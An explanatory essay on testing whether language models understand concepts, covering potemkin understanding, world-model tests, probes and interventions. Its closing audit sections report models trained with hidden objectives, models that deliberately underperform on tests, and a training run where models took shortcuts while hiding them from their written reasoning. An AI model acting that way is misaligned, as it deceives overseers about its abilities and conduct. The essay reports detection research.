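No tester can try every possible question, so some wrong rule will always fit the answers. Exams for people have the same problem, but teachers still rely on them. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams work for people and why they might not work for language models.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" defines X as the set of all texts relevant to a concept. An interpretation is a function *f* that assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to the others. Only one interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. People hold only the interpretations in a set F<sub>h</sub>, which is small because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will repeatedly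 get haiku wrong in the same way.

A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which every misunderstanding people have of a concept leads to at least one wrong answer. Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only two ways, shown in the second and third rows of this table.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem about traffic | 7-5-5 poem about traffic | 5-7-5 poem about snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
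| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 | no | no | no |
| Any 17 syllables in three lines | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, but never about snow | yes | no | no |

The two traffic poems form a keystone, because anyone with either human misunderstanding gets at least one of them wrong. A model might hold the interpretation in the last row, which no person holds. Such a model would pass the exam and then reject every haiku about snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend, and call each text that the model gets wrong a potemkin.

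Exams written for people are valid for models if F<sub>l</sub>, the set of interpretations that models can have, is the same as F<sub>h</sub>, the set that people can have. It would be enough for F<sub>l</sub> to contain nothing outside F<sub>h</sub>. Even if this condition fails, a model that scores 95% on one sample of exam questions should score about 95% on another sample from the same source. But we can't infer that the model can do the other things we expect of a person with that score, and these are usually the reason for giving the exam.

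### Definitions compared with use

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues took a correct definition as the keystone. They tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The procedure had four parts:

1. Ask the model to define the concept, and continue only if the definition is right.
2. Show it examples and ask whether each is a true instance.
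3. Ask it to write an instance that meets extra conditions, such as including a given word.
4. Ask it to edit an example so that it becomes an instance, or stops being one.

The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then completed a poem with "soft" where the missing word had to rhyme with "out". When asked separately, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme.

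The table gives the share of wrong answers after a correct definition.

| Model | Judging examples | Writing instances | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The published rates for judging examples, 0.55 overall, are twice the actual error rates because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that 1 means guessing. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this inflates the numbers. But the doubled rate has a reasonable meaning. If a model knows the answers to some yes-or-no questions and guesses the rest, half its guesses will be wrong, so twice the error rate is the share of questions it guessed. The post also halves the other two columns, which had not been doubled, and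 so reports error rates of 40% as 20%.

A model might make these errors because it has a consistent but wrong idea of a concept, or because its answers do not fit any single idea. To distinguish these explanations, Mancoridis and colleagues had models write instances and non-instances of concepts, then asked the same models to classify them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o disagreed with itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in about 31%. The rate was 2% or less for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The high rates are evidence against a consistent wrong idea, but some of the disagreements may be slips in writing, just as a person may write a bad rhyme and notice it on rereading.

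### Whether the rates measure misunderstanding

The blog post's main objection is that people can also recite a definition without being able to use it, as students who memorise definitions for exams may do. If so, a correct definition is not a keystone even for people, and failing to apply it is not unique to models. Mancoridis and colleagues partly accept this, saying that we might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. But they did not test people on the same tasks, so we don't know how much larger the gap between stating and using a definition is in models.

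They tried longer keystones, in which a model also had to judge several examples correctly, but this helped only modestly. However, their measure of success was strict, because a model had to answer ten further questions without a mistake. A model that is right 95% of the time would do that in only 60% of attempts.

Some failures may have come from the extra conditions on the examples that models had to write. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash misjudged 18% of the game-theory examples but failed on every one it had to write. The conditions included making all the payoffs different, or making a player choose an action with an exact probability in equilibrium. A model could have the concept of an equilibrium and still get the arithmetic wrong. The pattern was reversed for psychological biases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors in writing and editing examples, but differed from the experts in 31% of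 its judgements about posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Whether a post shows a bias is often debatable, and the majority view of three psychologists counted as the right answer.

Mancoridis and colleagues also built a test that needs no human markers. After answering an exam question correctly, a model writes related questions, answers them and grades its own answers. It also grades versions into which it has inserted a subtle error. The grades were wrong 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding. They argue that a wrong grade shows a misunderstanding in either the answer or the grading. That holds only if every such mistake concerns the concept, but a model could instead have miscalculated or inserted an error too small to matter.

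Models may also grade by different standards than people do. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models proposed counterexamples to definitions. Human raters accepted 32% of one set, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of it.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on the leading models of 2026. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) reports a similar test of two smaller models, using a game in which sellers choose where to stand along a line of customers. In 135 trials, GPT-4.1-mini stated the right principle 37 times and acted correctly once. GPT-5-mini stated it 36 times and acted correctly 20 times. Under one kind of prompt, GPT-5-mini stated the principle and acted correctly equally often, and the paper says that the gap between the two had closed. Its table still gives a gap of 14.8% for that prompt, apparently because the model got only the principle right in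 some trials and only the action right in others.

### The street map implied by a set of directions

A definition is one kind of evidence that a model has learned something general. Researchers also ask whether a model trained on sequences, such as the moves of a game, has learned the rules that produced them. The obvious test is whether the next move it predicts is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed how weak this test can be. Its example is a version of Connect 4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

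Their own tests apply Nerode's idea that two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are possible after both. For example, a town might have six intersections, with 1, 2 and 3 lying from west to east along one street and 4, 5 and 6 directly north of them. Traffic can only go east or north, and every trip starts at intersection 1.

| Turns so far | Intersection | Legal next turns | Is "east, east" possible? |
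|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | East or north | Yes |
| East | 2 | East or north | No |
| North, east | 5 | East | No |
| East, north | 5 | East | No |

The *compression* test takes two histories that lead to the same place, such as the last two rows. If the model allows a continuation after one but not the other, it has treated one place as two. The *distinction* test takes histories that lead to different places. Intersections 1 and 2 have the same legal next turns, so a model that confuses them will pass any test of single turns. A driver can go "east, east", "east, north, east" or "north, east, east" from 1 but not from 2. The test leaves out longer sequences that begin with one of these, such as "east, east, north". Vafa and colleagues call the share of these differences that the model captures *recall*. A model that allows only one of the three sequences from 1, and none from 2, has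 a recall of one third. They also measure *precision*, the share of the model's distinctions that are real.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections, but the models did badly on the new tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' directions, it contained streets with impossible orientations and others that passed over neighbouring streets.

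The faults mattered in practice because the models' route planning failed when the experimenters forced them to take detours. In the small town, a driver who planned to go "east, east, north" may find the road closed at intersection 2 and have to go north. Someone with the map will then turn east, but a system that has learned whole routes may continue with its plan and try to go north again, where there is no street. Vafa and colleagues found the same mixture of good performance and incoherent rules in logic puzzles and the board game Othello.

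A language model gives every turn at least a tiny probability, so the results depend partly on how small a probability the experimenter counts as "not allowed". Vafa and colleagues checked several thresholds. For most purposes, the detours are more convincing evidence, because they show the errors affecting a task that the model could otherwise do.

### From orbits to forces

A model may also reveal what it has learned by how it extends a few new examples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, based a test on this. In the town with six intersections, it would work as follows:

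1. Give each intersection a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Train the model a little further on a few routes, each with the label of the intersection where it ends.
3. Ask for the labels of routes that were not in this training.
4. Repeat with new random labels, and check whether routes to the same intersection keep getting the same label and routes to different ones do not.

Step 3 tests whether the model gives the same answer for "north, east" as for "east, north" each time. The individual answers don't have to be right, because the model may never have seen the label of that intersection. The test uses only the model's outputs, whereas a probe reads a property from a network's internal activity.

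For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict their positions. It did so almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen. They compared it to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who could predict orbits but not explain them. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of force:

F = G*m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*²

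Here *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter.

If the transformer had learned something like Newton's mechanics, it should have been able to predict forces after a few examples. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), and three of the five did not include distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

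The comparison was uneven because the transformer had only positions. The path of a light planet hardly depends on its own mass, so the mass has to be inferred from how far the planet moves its sun. The positions were rounded to about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the Sun, but even Jupiter moves the Sun by only about 0.005 of that distance. Even a perfect physicist might have been unable to work out a planet's mass from the same data, and so the size of the force on it. The lack of information about mass doesn't explain why the predictions failed to follow the distance. The strange formulas are also not necessarily laws that the network applies, because a search program will find some formula for any set of predictions, including bad ones.

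The Othello results suggest that models trained on games instead learn to group together boards with the same legal moves, which is all that this training required. In the same way, a model that attends only to the next turn would treat intersections 1 and 2 as one place. A transformer trained on Othello games was no better at treating identical boards alike than one that had never seen a game (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). When Vafa and colleagues trained game models to report the whole board, the reported board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the right set of next moves.

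A learner may also fail to extend a rule that it knows. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (Lake, Jagadish and Jiang, 2026) discusses a game in which people see a few numbers between 1 and 100 and judge which others the same hidden rule would produce. After 66 and 78, a standard statistical model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53. There are 16 such multiples and 50 even numbers, so two random draws would give this pair with a probability of 1/256 if the rule were "multiples of 6" and 1/2,500 if it were "even numbers". People mostly miss the multiples of 6, though they presumably know what multiples are. The test with forces measures what a network does readily with new examples, so a network that does poorly on it might still do well with better examples.

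### What makes a test fair

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes ability-based accounts, on which a machine understands something if its behaviour is good enough. People who accept such an account can still disagree about which tests to use. Mancoridis and colleagues think that tests designed for people overestimate what models understand. Others think that models do worse on many tests because of difficulties unrelated to the ability being tested.

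*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) further supports the first view. In it, people and models solved coloured-grid puzzles and stated the rule they had found. Of people's 2,334 correct rules, 122 (5%) were not the rule the puzzle's designer intended. Models referred to objects less often in their unintended rules than in their intended ones, but people did not. A score based only on the finished grids would treat all these solutions as equal. However, a stated rule may not be the one that produced the answer.

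Andrew Lampinen argued for the second view, making the same argument about grammar that Firestone made about image networks. Earlier experiments had suggested that people handle the grammar of sentences that contain other sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are on the table", better than language models do. But the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen gave a model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

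Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf described two mistakes of this kind in 2024. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test, even though other demands of the test may have caused the failure. The other is to deny that a model has an ability because its method differs from the human one. Mancoridis and colleagues could reply that they object to unfamiliar errors, not unfamiliar methods. In their view, such errors make a human exam a poor guide to the rest of a model's behaviour, even if its method is excellent.

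Whether a model fails a test can depend heavily on the conditions. In *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems whose state keeps changing, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 42.5% of the hard problems at medium reasoning effort and 69.0% at the highest setting, so testing it only at medium effort would have underestimated its ability. More effort doesn't always help, since a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 50.0% at every setting.

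The form of the answer can also affect a test's result. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested fourteen models on words in English and Chinese. When a model failed to produce a word, the experimenters asked it four times to choose from four options, with the options in different positions. They counted a word as recognised if the model chose it at least three times, and as missed if it did so at most once. Every model recognised more of these words than it missed, in both languages. Random guessing would have given 5% recognised and 74% missed. As a further check, the experimenters removed the right answer for four of the models to see how often a model would consistently choose another option.

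In 2024, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin proposed that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. On this account, a single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the model may not have been trying to do what the tester had in mind. But it is hard to say what trying means for a language model. A tester can vary the prompt, allow more reasoning or train the model a little further, but too much training may teach the model the ability instead of revealing it.

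*DistressBench* (2026) faced this problem when grading models' replies to people in crisis, because a reply that omits useful information looks the same whether the model could not provide it or merely didn't. When the experimenters gave models their own accounts of what was missing and had them answer again, the new replies met the requirement 53.2% of the time, so in those cases the models could evidently meet it under some conditions. The remaining cases do not prove inability, particularly as the models often defended their omissions. When the omission was a practical resource that the person could use, they explicitly endorsed it in 39.4% of their explanations.

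*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises a common argument: language models do impressive things, but they cannot solve some simple problem, so the impressive things do not involve real reasoning. Failure on a simple problem can establish that a model lacks a fully general method, but finding out how the model solved other problems requires tests on those problems.

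Cherep and colleagues respond to both sides by proposing more varied behavioural tests. For an agent that recommends products, they would change the products' ratings and see whether its recommendations follow the ratings or the customer's wishes. They also describe walking robots for which a simple oscillator that ignores the robot's sensors did about as well as trained controllers on standard tests. When the experimenters added noise to the sensors, the trained controllers got much worse, while the oscillator kept working. The noise revealed a difference in what the controllers relied on that the standard scores had hidden, without anyone examining their internals.

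They accept that researchers should also study the inside of a network, but point out that it is hard to use findings about its parts to describe what it will do in new situations. They think researchers should combine the two approaches, using behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal measurements to show what produces it.

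## Comparing behaviour with internal measurements on the same network, 2022 to 2026

Hunter could not observe what in a raccoon preserved the position of the light during the delay. A researcher who has a network's weights can record the activity of every unit for any input, change that activity and run the network again. Several groups have done this with networks whose behaviour they had also tested. They answered some questions that outputs leave open, but their measurements also have loopholes, some of which closely resemble those in behavioural tests.

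### Probes and interventions

A *probe* is a simple model that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's internal activity. They record the activity for many inputs, label each record with the true value of the property, train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results.

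A probe's main weakness is that it may read information the network does not use. Suppose a network for the task with squares and circles has two internal units. The first counts the corners in the picture, and the second registers how far to the right the figure is. The network answers "yes" if the first unit's value is above zero, and nothing depends on the second. A probe can still read the figure's position perfectly from the second unit. Similarly, a machine in Hunter's maze might store a record of times that a probe could read but the machine does not use.

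The remedy is an *intervention*, in which the researcher changes the internal state and observes the output. Setting the first unit to zero changes the answer from "yes" to "no", while changing the second unit does not affect it.

### The Othello network

Othello is a two-player board game on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move places a disc that traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to continue lists of moves such as "C5", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time.

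To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another network on games that did not open with C5, one of the four possible first moves. When tested on the omitted games, the network's top choice of move was illegal 0.02% of the time. It was therefore not reproducing memorised games, but the result does not show whether it keeps track of the board.

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Classifying every square as empty would give an error rate of 47%. The table gives the error rate at the best of the eight layers.

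| Network | Linear probe | Probe with two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, no training | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The first row is the control, an untrained network. Even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves, so an error rate of 25% does not show that a network has learned anything. The 1.7% error rate is far better, but if the probe's errors were independent, it would still get all 64 squares right on only about a third of boards.

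The linear probe's poor results depended on what it was trained to report. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg trained a linear probe to report whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and it read the board very accurately. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. Let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not. The disc is black when *t* and *m* are equal, and white when they differ. A linear probe given only *t* and *m* could not report the disc's colour, because no numbers *a*, *b* and *c* make *at* + *bm* + *c* positive for every black disc and negative for every white one.

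- The two black cases require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0. Adding them gives *c* > 0.
- The two white cases require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0. Adding them gives *c* < 0.

No such numbers exist, even though *t* and *m* together determine the colour. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing, just as an animal's failure on one test is weak evidence that it lacks an ability.

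To find out whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues intervened on it:

1. Take a game in progress and choose one square, for example one with a white disc.
2. Adjust the network's internal activity until the probe reports a black disc there.
3. Repeat the adjustment in each later layer, because the network partly restores the original disc.
4. Compare the network's preferred moves with the legal moves on the altered board.

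The researchers took the network's *N* most likely moves, where *N* was the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves in this list plus the legal ones missing from it. Over 1,000 boards, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the network's original predictions. Each illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs and at least 94% of the lists were perfect. On another 1,000 altered boards, which legal play can never produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the intervention. These boards could not have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes its moves from something like a board.

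Li and colleagues also measured how much changing each square affected the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected the move were almost always those that made it legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares also had an effect, as one would expect if the network had learned something about good play. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

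None of this shows that the network updates its board by the rules of Othello. Later investigators found that it relies on many narrow rules. One applies only if a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. This helps to reconcile the interventions with the behavioural tests in which Vafa and colleagues found incoherent rules in Othello networks, because a network can use an internal board and still compute it with a set of narrow rules that sometimes fails.

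### When a network may be said to have a world model

People often describe such results by saying that a network has a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, proposed an operational criterion for the term. They start with a world *w*, such as a game of Othello, and a simplified description φ(*w*), such as the board. The network turns data about the world into an internal state *z*. The state contains a world model if some simple function *g* gives *g*(*z*) ≈ φ(*w*). The experimenter must decide in advance which functions count as simple, such as only linear ones. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases.

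| Condition | What it excludes | The Othello network |
|---|---|---|
| Learned: no equally simple function gets the description from the input | Information that was already easy to read in the data | A linear function of the moves shows which squares are occupied, but not the colours |
| Emergent: no equally simple function gets it from the output | A description that the task itself demands | Different boards can have the same legal moves |
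| Causal: the description predicts how the output changes | Information that the network does not use | The interventions changed the moves as predicted |

Researchers have found that linear probes can read the locations of places from language models. But simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of those locations, so the models may not have had to learn one.

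A description can meet the causal condition without explaining everything the network does. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of product reviews and found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. Fixing the unit at one value made the network write favourable reviews and fixing it at another made it write unfavourable ones, but the unit did not determine the words of the reviews.

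Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's criterion concerns the inside of a system, unlike the behavioural tests of Vafa and colleagues. A program that looks up every position in noughts and crosses could predict the board perfectly, but they think it unhelpful to say that the program has a model of the game. Whether a network meets the criterion still depends on the experimenter's choices. With linear functions, the Othello network does badly when the labels are "black" and "white" but well when they are "mine" and "theirs". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also allow that a network may combine a world model with unreliable shortcuts, so meeting the criterion does not guarantee sensible behaviour in new situations.

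### The same picture from differently organised networks

Whereas the Othello researchers knew what they were looking for inside the network, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared the whole organisation of two networks that give the same outputs. Each network draws a single picture by taking a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre as inputs and giving the colour there as output. The finished picture therefore shows the network's response to every input in the test. Each internal unit's activity across all the points also forms a picture, so a person can see what the unit contributes.

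One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program made variations of the networks that drew them. After many generations, with no target set, one line of pictures came to look like a skull. Kumar and colleagues rebuilt the skull network in a standard layered form, then trained a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull. They used gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Its picture looked identical to the original.

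Inside the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained copy, the units showed irregular patches, and the two sides matched only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, some weights opened the mouth or closed one eye while the picture remained a skull. In the copy, changing a weight distorted the picture without producing meaningful changes of this kind.

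They call the copy's organisation *fractured* because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several disconnected pieces, and *entangled* because features that should be independent affect each other. They also changed many weights at once in random directions, and the two networks still differed. Because this test does not depend on how anyone describes the units, it answers the objection that the copy might look orderly if somebody combined its units differently.

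Viewers judged these differences by eye, but Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored them numerically in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. They changed each weight slightly, asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull, and calculated the share of weights for which the answer was yes. They also tried to get better-organised networks from gradient descent by removing units whose activity nearly duplicated another's. These networks scored above zero on all three test pictures, while networks reduced to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero. The score also depended on the number of layers, and it peaked at a different depth for each picture.

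Gradient descent therefore does not always produce the disorder that Kumar and colleagues found. But the score depends on the vision-language model's judgement, and the networks that scored higher also tended to copy their pictures more accurately. These networks differed from one another in their outputs as well as their organisation, unlike the two skull networks.

### Whether new learning would reveal the difference

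A tester can't learn more by collecting further pictures from the two skull networks, because each network produces only one. The theorems about recovering weights from outputs don't help either, because they require the exact output for every possible input. But the networks might behave differently if they had to learn something new.

A much smaller pair of networks shows how this could happen. Network A has one weight, *w*, and outputs *w* times the absolute value of its input, *x*. Network B does the same but uses one weight, *u*, for positive inputs and another, *v*, for negative ones. All three weights start at 1, so both networks give the same output for every input. A tester then trains each network on one new example, with input *x* = 1 and target output 2.

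| | Output for 1, before | Output for −1, before | Output for 1, after | Output for −1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Network B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The example changes *w* in network A, which affects both sides. In network B it changes only *u*, so the symmetry breaks. The tester has to train the networks but not look at their weights, so this is still a behavioural test, much like the savings tests for forgotten text.

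Kumar and colleagues argue that disorganised networks will be worse at learning, generalising and creating new things. Their main experiments do not test this, because they vary weights rather than train the networks on new tasks. Kumar and colleagues also look for signs of the problem in language models. GPT-3, for example, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. This is good evidence that the kind of object affected GPT-3's arithmetic, but not of how that arithmetic was organised internally. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. Kumar and colleagues suggest that its arithmetic may have become unified, or that it may have had more separate pieces covering more cases.

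Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, came closer to a test. They trained a network together with a small second network that had to compress and reconstruct the first one's internal activity. This in effect penalised the main network for activity too irregular to compress. With this addition, gradient descent produced a network whose butterfly was almost identical to an ordinary network's but whose internal patterns were more regular.

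They then used the method on division modulo 97, where *x* divided by *y* is the whole number from 0 to 96 that gives *x* when multiplied by *y*, ignoring multiples of 97. So 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98. Transformers trained on some of these problems first learn the training answers and only much later solve the rest. The best version of the new method cut the typical number of training steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems by a factor of about 12.

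This suggests that pressure towards regular activity helps a network generalise. It does not show that two networks with the same outputs learn differently afterwards, because the transformers were still learning their first task. A direct test would train both butterfly networks, or both skull networks, to draw a slightly different picture and compare what happened to the parts that were meant to stay the same.

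### Answers that a probe can read first

In one of Sheppard and colleagues' ordinary training runs, a transformer's accuracy on new division problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands of steps while regular patterns were already forming inside it. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for the answers themselves inside the network. He trained small transformers on an invented world of things and relations. Each question named a starting point and a chain of relations to follow, and there were 40 possible answers. He then trained linear probes to read the right answer from the network's internal activity on questions it had not yet answered correctly.

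| How the questions were written | Probe on the trained network | Probe on an untrained network | Score expected from answer frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| In symbols | 10.2% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| In English-like sentences | 5.6% | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The result for symbols is fairly good evidence that some information about the answer was present before the network could output it. The result for sentences is much weaker evidence, because it barely exceeds the score a probe could get from the frequency of each answer alone. Neither score suggests that the network had already computed the answer and was failing to output it.

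Lam-Muir did not plot the probe's score through training because he found that the curve would be misleading. The probe used only questions that the network still got wrong, and that group changed as the network learned. Suppose the probe scores 12% on 50 easy questions and 4% on 50 hard ones, for an average of 8%. If the network learns to answer the easy questions, they leave the group and the average drops to 4%, even if the network processes the hard ones exactly as before. Lam-Muir looked for a fixed set of questions that would avoid this problem, but found none that covered all 40 answers adequately, even across two successive checkpoints.

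On the sentence version, the network took 13,055 passes through its training schedule to master chains of three relations, then only 8 more to master chains of four. Lam-Muir points out that neither the learning curve nor the probes establish that the network built a general method in the long first stage and then reused it, because neither identifies the computation. He recommends changing an intermediate result inside the network to see whether the final answer changes accordingly, as in the Othello experiments.

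### Internal geometry in sessions sorted by behaviour

Researchers can also combine the two kinds of evidence by sorting trials by behaviour and then looking for an internal difference between the groups. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task with four nonsense words. For each word, a person or language model chose "left" or "right" and learned whether the choice had earned money. The correct responses to all four words reversed at unannounced moments.

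After the reversal, someone who has learned each word separately has to relearn all four, while someone who has worked out that there are two sets of rules can infer from one mistake that the rules have switched and answer the other three words correctly. Zeng and Wang therefore classified a session as showing inference if answers to the first of these other words after a mistake were right significantly more often than chance.

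They then examined the open-weight models' internal activity. They trained a probe to distinguish the two sets of rules using the activity for some of the words, and tested it on the others. This applies a generalization test to an internal state instead of a response. They also measured whether switching the rules moved the activity in the same direction for different words. This measure, the parallelism score, is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.

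| Measurement | Sessions with inference | Sessions without |
|---|---|---|
| Which word the model had received, read by a probe | 99% | 99% |
| Which rules applied, tested on other words | 85% | 75% |
| Parallelism score for the rules | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The models represented the words equally well in sessions with and without inference, so the sessions with inference did not simply have clearer activity overall. But larger models showed inference more often and tended to have more orderly internal activity, so part of the difference between the sessions may come from model size.

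Zeng and Wang also trained models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict the text of the task. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 43.2%. Applying the same training only to the lower layers improved accuracy by about 5 percentage points, which was not significant, while applying it to the higher layers improved accuracy by about 21 points. This difference makes it less likely that the models improved simply because they had extra training. The intervention was much less precise than changing one disc in the Othello network. It altered the weights and used labels showing which set of rules applied, so it may have taught the models something about the task as well as rearranging what they had already learned.

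### Audits with and without internal access

In the studies so far, the researchers knew which property to look for, but an auditor may not. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this situation by training a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

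The result favours fuller access but does not show how much the weights contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data. There were also only four teams. If one was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and another team tried to identify those models. The second team could not do this reliably from the models' answers or their internal activity, although probes of that activity were more promising than answers alone. Further training was more informative, because a single correct demonstration was enough to restore the hidden performance. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that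 a model had been underperforming deliberately.

*AuditBench* (2026) made a larger comparison, using 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. An automated investigator tried to discover each model's behaviour with different sets of tools. Tools for examining the models' insides sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that sent the models a wide variety of messages. Internal access therefore does not always help in practice, since an investigator also has to know how to use the measurements.

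### Written reasoning as output

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. The model produces this text one token at a time, like the answer, so the text is behaviour rather than an internal measurement. It can affect the answer, because the model receives it as input for the next tokens. But it may leave out things that affected the answer, or describe a method that the model did not use.

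In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another worked out that the last digit must be 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method also gives 95, but it poorly describes what the researchers measured inside the model.

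Training can also change what a model writes about its methods without changing the methods to match. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. To notice the change, a tester has to compare the reasoning with what the model did, which requires a separate way of detecting shortcuts but not necessarily access to the model's internals.
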